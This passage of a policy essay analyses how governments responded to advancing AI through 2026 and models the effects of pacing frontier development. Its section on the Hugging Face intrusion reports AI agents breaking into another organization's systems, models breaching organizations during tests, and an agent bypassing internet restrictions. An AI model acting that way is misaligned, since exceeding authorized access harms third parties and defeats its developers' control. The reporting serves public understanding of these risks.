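| Poor judgement of the danger | Governments do too little, or miss a new danger entirely | Weakens it if the error stays constant; can reverse it if they miss the danger |
| Fear of rivals | Governments pay for dangerous technology and neglect precautions | Reverses it if faster progress makes the rivalry sufficiently worse |
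| Favours to organized groups | Rules protect those groups and leave the main danger in place | Weakens it, and can reverse it if the danger keeps growing |
| Half-alarm about AI | Governments race to build the technology they should control | Reverses it if full understanding takes years, however fast AI advances |

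## How governments have responded to advancing AI

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, acknowledged in a June 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*) that the underlying risk of an AI catastrophe "is actually pretty high". He was still optimistic because he saw a "self-modulating aspect" to the danger, and he thought humanity could solve a problem if it collectively put its mind to it. PPC Land (2025), a marketing trade publication, summarized this as a safety mechanism based on people's tendency to coordinate when they face a threat.

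Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to Pichai in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They often meet people in the AI industry who expect regulation to fix the problem, and policymakers who think the companies have it under control. If each group waits for the other, greater danger may not lead to any response. They add that no government had come close to a serious response by August 2025.

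Pichai's claim resembles the planner models, in which precautions grow stronger as danger rises. If he is right, we would expect governments to have tightened their rules on AI since 2023. Those rules would make faster progress safer only if they also addressed the most dangerous systems and took effect soon enough.

### Laws outside Washington

China has responded quickly to advancing AI, but mostly to dangers other than losing control of it. It had binding rules for generative AI in force by August 2023, five months after OpenAI released GPT-4. These mainly govern what AI services offered to the public may generate and how they use data. Further rules, covering services that imitate human companions, took effect in July 2026, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*.

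The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules until August 2026.

The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay's effect on existential risk is limited because the duties for general-purpose models are separate.

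The EU's timetable resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of safety measures on a fixed schedule. In 2024, legislators set an enforcement date that did not depend on how fast AI advanced. They later postponed part of the timetable, even though AI was advancing quickly.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) predicts that how California implements the law will affect AI governance around the world. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027.

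Both laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. A company that publishes its plans and follows them can still train new models as fast as it likes. Other state bills would give outsiders a larger role in checking companies. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed independent bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Illinois legislators have also considered the subject in SB 315.

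The United Kingdom has no comparable law. Its government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but its *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), published more than two years later, listed no such bill. The country has instead invested in expertise through an AI testing institute with about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. This gives the government more knowledge of the danger but no power to stop a dangerous model.

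### The US federal government

The United States matters most because its companies build many of the most capable models. Its policy became stricter, then looser. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

In June 2026, Trump partly changed course by signing an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a major change. The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

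On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern behind the order.

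According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic argued that other capable models could have supplied the same information. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards. The order was the first government action to lead a company to suspend general access to a model. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

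The order is the best evidence for Pichai's view that a government will act when it sees a danger. It came three days after the release, much faster than any legislature could have acted. But it restricted only who could use the models and did not limit how Anthropic trained the next one. It also depended on outside researchers finding a problem, and companies had no published standard they could have met in advance.

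Federal interventions do not always favour caution. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a model without safeguards against its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The US government finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check this monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee of each company's board review the results.

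Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this one-page agreement as a step in the opposite direction from June's order. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. A company that skips an audit would face no immediate penalty other than embarrassment.

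The same law firm describes an investigation of several leading AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The investigation is likely to compel documents and testimony from executives. It could lead to penalties for unfair or deceptive conduct under existing law, but it does not set safety standards for new models.

The federal centre that tests AI models has weakened. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked it to report informally to the White House. Critics worry about political interference, while others hope the connection will bring more money and influence.

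### The United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September to discuss the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House expected the first meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments could not agree on a name for the subject. The American statement uses "Super Intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese statement uses "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

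US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could ease the fear of rivals that makes governments reluctant to slow down, but the agreement does not limit what either country may build. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

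Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued a binding rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this as closing a loophole in export controls. The rule may slow Chinese AI, but it does not make American models safer.

| Measure | Binding? | What it does | In effect |
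|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Limits content and data use in public services | August 2023 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Requires testing, risk reduction and incident reports | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Yes | Sets conditions for uses such as hiring | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Requires published safety plans and incident reports | January 2026 |
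| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Similar to California's law | January 2027 |
| US review before release | No | Asks companies for up to 30 days to assess models | June 2026 |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Barred foreign nationals from two models | 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Asks for internal controls and outside audits | Signed September 2026; first targets December 2026 |
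| US rule on rented chips | Yes | Limits Chinese developers' access to computing power | November 2026 |
| US-China dialogue | No | Provides for talks and incident alerts | Agreed September 2026 |

### After the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

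Companies were the first to slow down. On 18 August, 33 days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organizations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

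These pauses are examples of slowing down during a response lag, which the lag model favours. But the companies themselves decided how long the pauses lasted and what they covered. OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, 23 days after it started its largest run. It then paused training and other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

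The White House accord came 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force told AI companies to report incidents and had 120 days to produce a report, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December, officials and the companies that signed the accord set its first deadlines. The companies would hire external auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

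Almost five months after the intrusion, the federal government had obtained promises and deadlines but had not adopted a binding safety rule in response. The FTC investigation may not count as a response, because it began before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026).

The intrusion also exposed a gap in existing rules. OpenAI was still testing the agents involved, so a review before public release could have come too late. Rules would have to cover how companies use AI systems internally as well as what they sell.

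Legislators have begun to draft laws that would let the government block unsafe AI models. A Senate draft in September would have done this and given AI companies a legal duty of care, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, there were three serious federal proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

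They consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and it is the first bill to address pacing directly. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to approve the order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale.

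As of early December, Congress had not agreed which of these ideas to adopt, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so without Trump's support, a safety law would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

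### Response lags and the speed of AI progress

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is about a sixtyfold increase, or six doublings, in 29 months. (METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.)

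METR found that the length of these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about four months, based on tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The table compares both rates with the delays before governments acted.

| Interval | Length | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4 months each |
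|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to China's generative AI rules | 5 months | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 to the EU's duties for general-purpose models | 29 months | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 to California's SB 53 | 34 months | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 to the EU's power to fine | 41 months | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 to New York's RAISE Act | 46 months | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| Hugging Face disclosure to the White House accord | 2.5 months | 0.4 | 0.6 |
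| Hugging Face disclosure to the target for hiring auditors | 5.5 months | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Passage of the SAFE AI Act to most of its measures | 18 months | 2.6 | 4.5 |

In the response-lag model with steady percentage growth, acceleration raises risk when the lag exceeds about 1.4 doubling times, or roughly six to ten months at the rates above. The EU, California and New York all took much longer than this to respond after GPT-4. At the faster rate, task length would grow more than twentyfold during even the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act.

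These comparisons assume that danger grows in proportion to the length of task an AI can complete, which nobody has shown. A model that can complete tasks twice as long may be much more than twice as dangerous, or hardly more dangerous.

The result also depends on when action became warranted. GPT-4 may have posed almost no existential risk. If serious danger began only in April 2026, when Anthropic thought its Mythos Preview model too risky for general release, then governments in Europe and California acted early, because their rules were already in force. But if their transparency and testing requirements are not enough to control such models, the lag is still growing. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028, 27 months after Mythos Preview.

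### A growing response or an outpaced one

There is a reasonable case that Pichai was right. In 2023, American AI companies made voluntary promises and few governments had laws aimed at frontier models. By the end of 2026, Europe and California had such laws, New York's was about to take effect, and members of both US parties supported bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Even a president who dislikes restrictions had temporarily forced a powerful model off the market. Yudkowsky and Soares's description of politicians who leave the problem to engineers was less accurate than it had been in August 2025.

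Public opinion also points toward stronger policy. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll after the November elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Nat Purser, who works on US policy at an institute that supports mandatory AI audits, told the Associated Press she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier.

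But public concern does not always lead to rules against the greatest danger. In the same elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, whose electricity use affects people directly. The White House's legislative proposals from March focused on children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education. Restricting data centres might slow AI a little, but it would not set a standard for when a model is too dangerous to train.

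Current evidence seems to favour the less optimistic reading. The binding laws mostly require companies to test and report, and the proposals that could stop a dangerous project are not yet law. The United States withdrew a reporting requirement in 2025 and let its testing centre decline in 2026, so greater danger did not reliably lead to stronger policy. Governments are doing more than before, but AI capabilities have been growing faster than the government response.

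Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, enough time to write good legislation. That would depend on how legislators used the time. The EU, for example, gave itself two years to prepare for its obligations for high-risk AI systems, then asked for more time.

This record is too short to test the planner models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated planner would not be making sacrifices yet either, and less than four years of AI policy is very little evidence of what governments will do over centuries.

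It is also hard to tell what governments are responding to. Between 2023 and 2026, AI became more capable, progress sped up, incidents became more serious and voters became more worried. Researchers could separate these possible causes by comparing similar countries that faced different levels of danger.

Nobody knows yet how much any of these measures has reduced existential risk. A year without catastrophe might mean that the rules worked, that the companies' own precautions worked, or that the danger was never very high. There is also no AI accident on record that killed many people. Such an accident might make governments act within days, as the Commerce Department did in June, or it might lead to more hearings and another voluntary agreement.

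## Speeding up AI alone: safety research and competition

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that all technologies speed up together, but subsidizing data centres or restricting chips mainly changes the speed of AI. Since 2002, Nick Bostrom has recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, which he calls differential technological development. For AI, this means doing more safety research for each step in capability.

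In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Gan summarizes, he argues that slower progress could allow another year or two to align AI systems, understand what happens inside them, and test them. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that other AI executives, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon supported the idea.

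Amodei's argument works if the pace of safety research doesn't depend on the pace of AI development. But if AI systems do much of the safety research, slowing AI would slow that research too. Amodei thinks current models already let safety researchers get much more done than they could a few years earlier.

Researchers also learn about danger by building stronger systems. In 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, think the letter now seems premature, because people had learned a great deal from stronger systems, which had done no significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These lessons lower risk only if somebody turns them into safeguards before the next model arrives.

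### Safety research in Gan's model

Gan's model follows one company from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The company's computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses half of its compute for capability research (work that makes models stronger), 45 percent to serve customers, and 5 percent for safety research.

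Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard rate of every later model:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(-S)

Here h(F) is the state risk of having a model of capability F, and k(F) is the transition risk of each further unit of capability. A month of safety research at the usual share reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent, and a year reduces it by about 64 percent.

At full speed, the whole period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when the company moves through the upper half of the capability scale.

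The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. The project also judged that a strict regulator could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start produces exactly this reduction. The large benefit of a year's delay is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a result.

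We can use Gan's equations to compare the two views of safety research. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if AI development runs at half or double speed throughout.

| | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research keeps its own pace | 43% | 75% | 87% |
| Safety research changes pace with AI | 88% | 75% | 65% |

The bottom row is close to the balanced acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study. The company knows as much about safety at each level of capability as it would have at the original speed, but it spends half as long at each level, so state risk halves. In the top row, the company reaches each level knowing half as much about safety, which raises risk more than the shorter exposure lowers it.

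If AI development doubled in speed, safety research would have to become about 1.6 times as productive per month to keep the risk unchanged. That figure depends on Gan's assumption that half the full-speed danger is state risk. Safety research would have to double its pace if all of the danger were transition risk, but would hardly need to speed up if all of it were state risk.

Nobody knows whether AI will help safety research as much as it helps capability research. In Gan's main scenario, stronger models make capability research ten times faster by the end of the period but do not speed up safety research.

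### Slowing down without learning anything

Suppose that safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero. Adding up the danger by level of capability gives

X = ∫ h(F) / Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Slower progress raises the state risk (the first integral) and leaves the transition risk (the second) unchanged. In Gan's scenario, cutting the research share from 50 to 7.7 percent lengthens the period from 18 to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

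A pause can lower the chance of catastrophe even if nobody learns anything from it. Compute keeps growing while the company waits, so the company later crosses the most dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it, because the company is then waiting with a more dangerous model.

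This benefit disappears if rapid development is more dangerous per step than slow development (ζ above 1). The AI Futures Project worries about this possibility and warns that unused compute could produce a very fast burst of progress once a pause ends.

### Putting safety first

Delay is much more valuable if the company uses it for safety research. Under Gan's most cautious policy, the company puts all of its compute into safety research for up to a year and does not improve its models. It then develops them on the original schedule, a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so it needs only one eighth of it, instead of half, to keep to that schedule, and the rest still goes to safety research.

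Under this policy, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the main scenario, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and receive nothing for the first two and a half years. A company could hardly survive that long without outside money. A milder version stops development for 7.5 months, reduces the value of five years of services by 4.1 percent, and leaves an 8 percent risk at the assumed productivity.

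This gain comes mostly from how the company uses its compute rather than from the delay. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies that also finish a year late but leave safety research at 5 percent of compute see their risk fall only to 47 percent.

The timing of a pause matters too. A short pause saves the danger that its new knowledge will later prevent, minus the danger of waiting with the current model. If m is the knowledge gained per month, A the cumulative risk still ahead, and w the hazard rate while waiting, each month of pause lowers cumulative risk by about

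m · A - w

At the start, with safety research at its usual share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 - 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls to zero by month 15.9. A government that took 16 months to arrange such a pause would get no benefit from it, and a longer delay would make the pause harmful.

Some people would rather delay a pause until AI is good enough to do the safety research. Gan's model gives this idea only limited support. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, pausing immediately is still best. If half of the early knowledge also turns out to be useless for later models, the best time to pause moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then only reduces the risk from 30 percent to 27 percent. The scenario doesn't cover an AI system that makes safety research twenty or a hundred times as productive, which could change this result.

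### Taking compute from customers

A company can also do more safety research without slowing AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) describes a case in which the extra research reduces only the services customers receive. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share, and every new model arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a lower assumed risk at full speed.

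Using this compute early helps because the knowledge gained makes every later AI system safer. By the model's equations, spreading the same compute evenly would raise the safety share to about 15 percent throughout and leave a risk of about 58 percent.

Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point at this budget. Each unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a unit taken from customers, because slower development gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate. But slower development also means customers get better models later. The regulator should take compute only from customers if they could use more than 63.5 percent of it once development is complete, and otherwise should cut capability research too.

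The answer also depends on how much compute a company now uses for research. Gan cites accounts in which at least 73 percent of one frontier company's compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the cheaper source of compute.

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute during one week in 2026, according to the company's figures.

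### What a regulator would have to observe

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to pace a company. Gan sets out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one.

| Rule | The project's example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its compute, and what safety research it publishes |
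| Lag on research models | Researchers use only models at least nine months old | Which model the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | At most 1% existential risk a month for each company | The hazard rate, as outside assessors judge it |

Some of this is practical, because large amounts of compute are hard to hide and cloud providers can tell training a model from serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may also make it more useful. The policy of putting safety first depends on this distinction more than any other, because a company that passed off capability research as safety research would still create the danger without providing the protection.

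Limits on compute fix when each model arrives but leave its risk uncertain. Under a risk ceiling, the regulator commits to a maximum level of risk and must accept whatever delay is needed to meet it.

Gan asks when a regulator could promise both a ceiling and a delay of no more than a year. If the ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, safety research must make the final model 57 times less dangerous. No policy can achieve this with a delay of a year or less if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the main scenario assumes. At half the assumed productivity, keeping to the ceiling would require a 25-month delay under Gan's enforcement rule. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government that made both promises today would not know whether it could keep them.

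### Why companies race

A company that gains from safety and controls its own compute could adopt these policies without government involvement, but competition gives it a reason not to. In Gan's race model, three companies each choose how much compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all three, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

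Acting together, the three companies would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percent, enough to make up for the wait. A company acting alone counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, so it requires a reduction of 0.75 percent. The prize raises that threshold by another 7.5 percentage points. The companies therefore race through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent risk, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would take 69 months and leave a 6 percent risk.

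If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, so this achieves much less than the common rule. A voluntary pledge does not last, because each company would gain by breaking it.

These results do not show that the prize drives real companies, because Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research and then sets the contest for the prize just strong enough to make them choose that. The model is more informative about how companies respond to a new rule. Suppose a regulator makes all three companies spend 25 percent of their compute on safety. If they kept their original speed, the risk would fall to about 46 percent by the model's equations. But lower danger makes racing more attractive, so the companies put all their remaining compute into research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent.

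Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord, which provides for audits of companies' safety controls but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the accord would not slow the race. The model may exaggerate how far companies would offset new safety measures, because its customers bring in no revenue, so a company loses nothing by abandoning them.

Publishing research could remove the incentive to race. If all three companies published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish after a delay and keep some research private. Published findings also help rivals abroad.

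Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, whereas the companies in Gan's model choose one level of research for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh assume that AI is safe until its capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate, and that the hazard rate grows with the distance above that threshold.

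If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing cannot last, because each firm would rather wait for safety to catch up than risk losing all its future profits. At levels in between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when safety can advance almost as fast as the firms can.

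Restraint is also harder if firms can hide their strongest models for a while, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Rules that make firms disclose the capabilities of unreleased models could therefore slow a race without directly limiting the speed of development. Firms that underestimate the danger would still race, even if they knew each other's capabilities.

### When extra resources make a race safer

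A government can speed up AI by giving firms more money or chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how this affects the risk of catastrophe. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

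More firms make the race more dangerous, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives if there are few firms, but more likely if the number of firms is above the critical number.

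A simplified hypothetical race shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose the chance that a firm's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of resources the firm spends on speed. A firm gains 1 if it wins safely, loses 1 in any catastrophe, and gets nothing if a rival wins safely. It also discounts later gains and losses. With the original resources, a firm that spent everything on speed would reach AGI at a yearly rate equal to its discount rate. If each firm chooses its best response to the others, the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe is as follows.

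| Number of firms | Original resources | Ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 27.0% |

Extra resources bring the end of the race closer. With two firms, each expects to gain on average when the race ends, so a closer end makes its current position more valuable, and it spends more on safety to protect that position. With four firms, each expects to lose on average, so a closer end makes its position worse and gambling on victory more attractive by comparison.

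The size of these effects depends on the invented numbers, but the reversal matters for policy. A tax on computing power would slow AI in both cases, but in a race between two firms it could also make them less careful. In the interview, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain enough support to pursue safety as well as capability. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

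Both ideas require a capable government. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits, and limiting competitors would give those companies what they want. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may call for regulation partly because common rules would relieve the pressure to keep up. Firms' support for pacing is therefore weak evidence that it serves the public.

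### What a rival country changes

A country that slows its own companies may lose its lead to another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

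A lead therefore limits how long a country can pause on its own, but a short pause can still be worthwhile. By the equations of Gan's main model, moving all of the customers' compute to safety with no delay at all would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 29 percent. With a 4.4-month pause, followed by development on the original schedule with all spare compute in safety, it would fall to about 9 percent. A 12-month pause would lower it to 2 percent. The first few months of lead are worth far more than the last few, at least if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. (A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in about 4.4 months.)

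These figures leave out the danger from the follower's own AI. Some rules that make the leader safer raise the total risk to the world. A risk ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous models with less safety knowledge. A lag on research models does the same. Compute floors avoid much of this problem because they spread the delay more evenly. Preventing the theft or spread of the leader's ideas also helps, because it gives the leader more time for safety work.

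The case for slowing also depends on what a country would lose by falling behind. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, studies when a temporary lead in AGI becomes a lasting economic advantage. It warns that governments may overreact to leads that would soon disappear, or underestimate those that would last. A government that mistakes a brief lead for a permanent one will refuse a pause that would have done it little lasting economic harm.

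Fear of a catastrophe may not restrain either side. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are both accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary investment theory predicts that they would wait until they knew more. Waiting protects an investor if a rival goes bankrupt, but a country that waits would still suffer a global catastrophe caused by its rival.

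If both countries pause, neither gives up its position, and both can continue safety research. Each could still gain by secretly resuming development, so they need inspections that would reveal cheating in time to respond. Gan finds that detecting cheating in time becomes harder as the pause goes on, because compute keeps growing and a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than 6 after two years.

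In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8. If inspections cost twice as much, no agreement is possible. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause together for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040, which is nearly twice the longest of these periods.

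## Whether policy advice should assume optimal or realistic governments

Governments would have to run the taxes, pauses and inspections that might slow a race between companies or countries. The planner models that favour speed also depend on governments. An adviser can assume the best available policy response, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly do, or the response governments seem likely to give.

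### What the optimal assumption is good for

A model that assumes an optimal government can show whether lasting survival is possible at all, even if real governments don't behave optimally. If even a perfect government could not push the hazard rate toward zero, there would be little point in asking for a better one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner built their model partly for this purpose. They made technology raise the danger unless policy changes, so any lasting safety in the model has to come from policy. They also present optimal policy as one extreme and safety measures on a fixed schedule as the other, so neither is a forecast.

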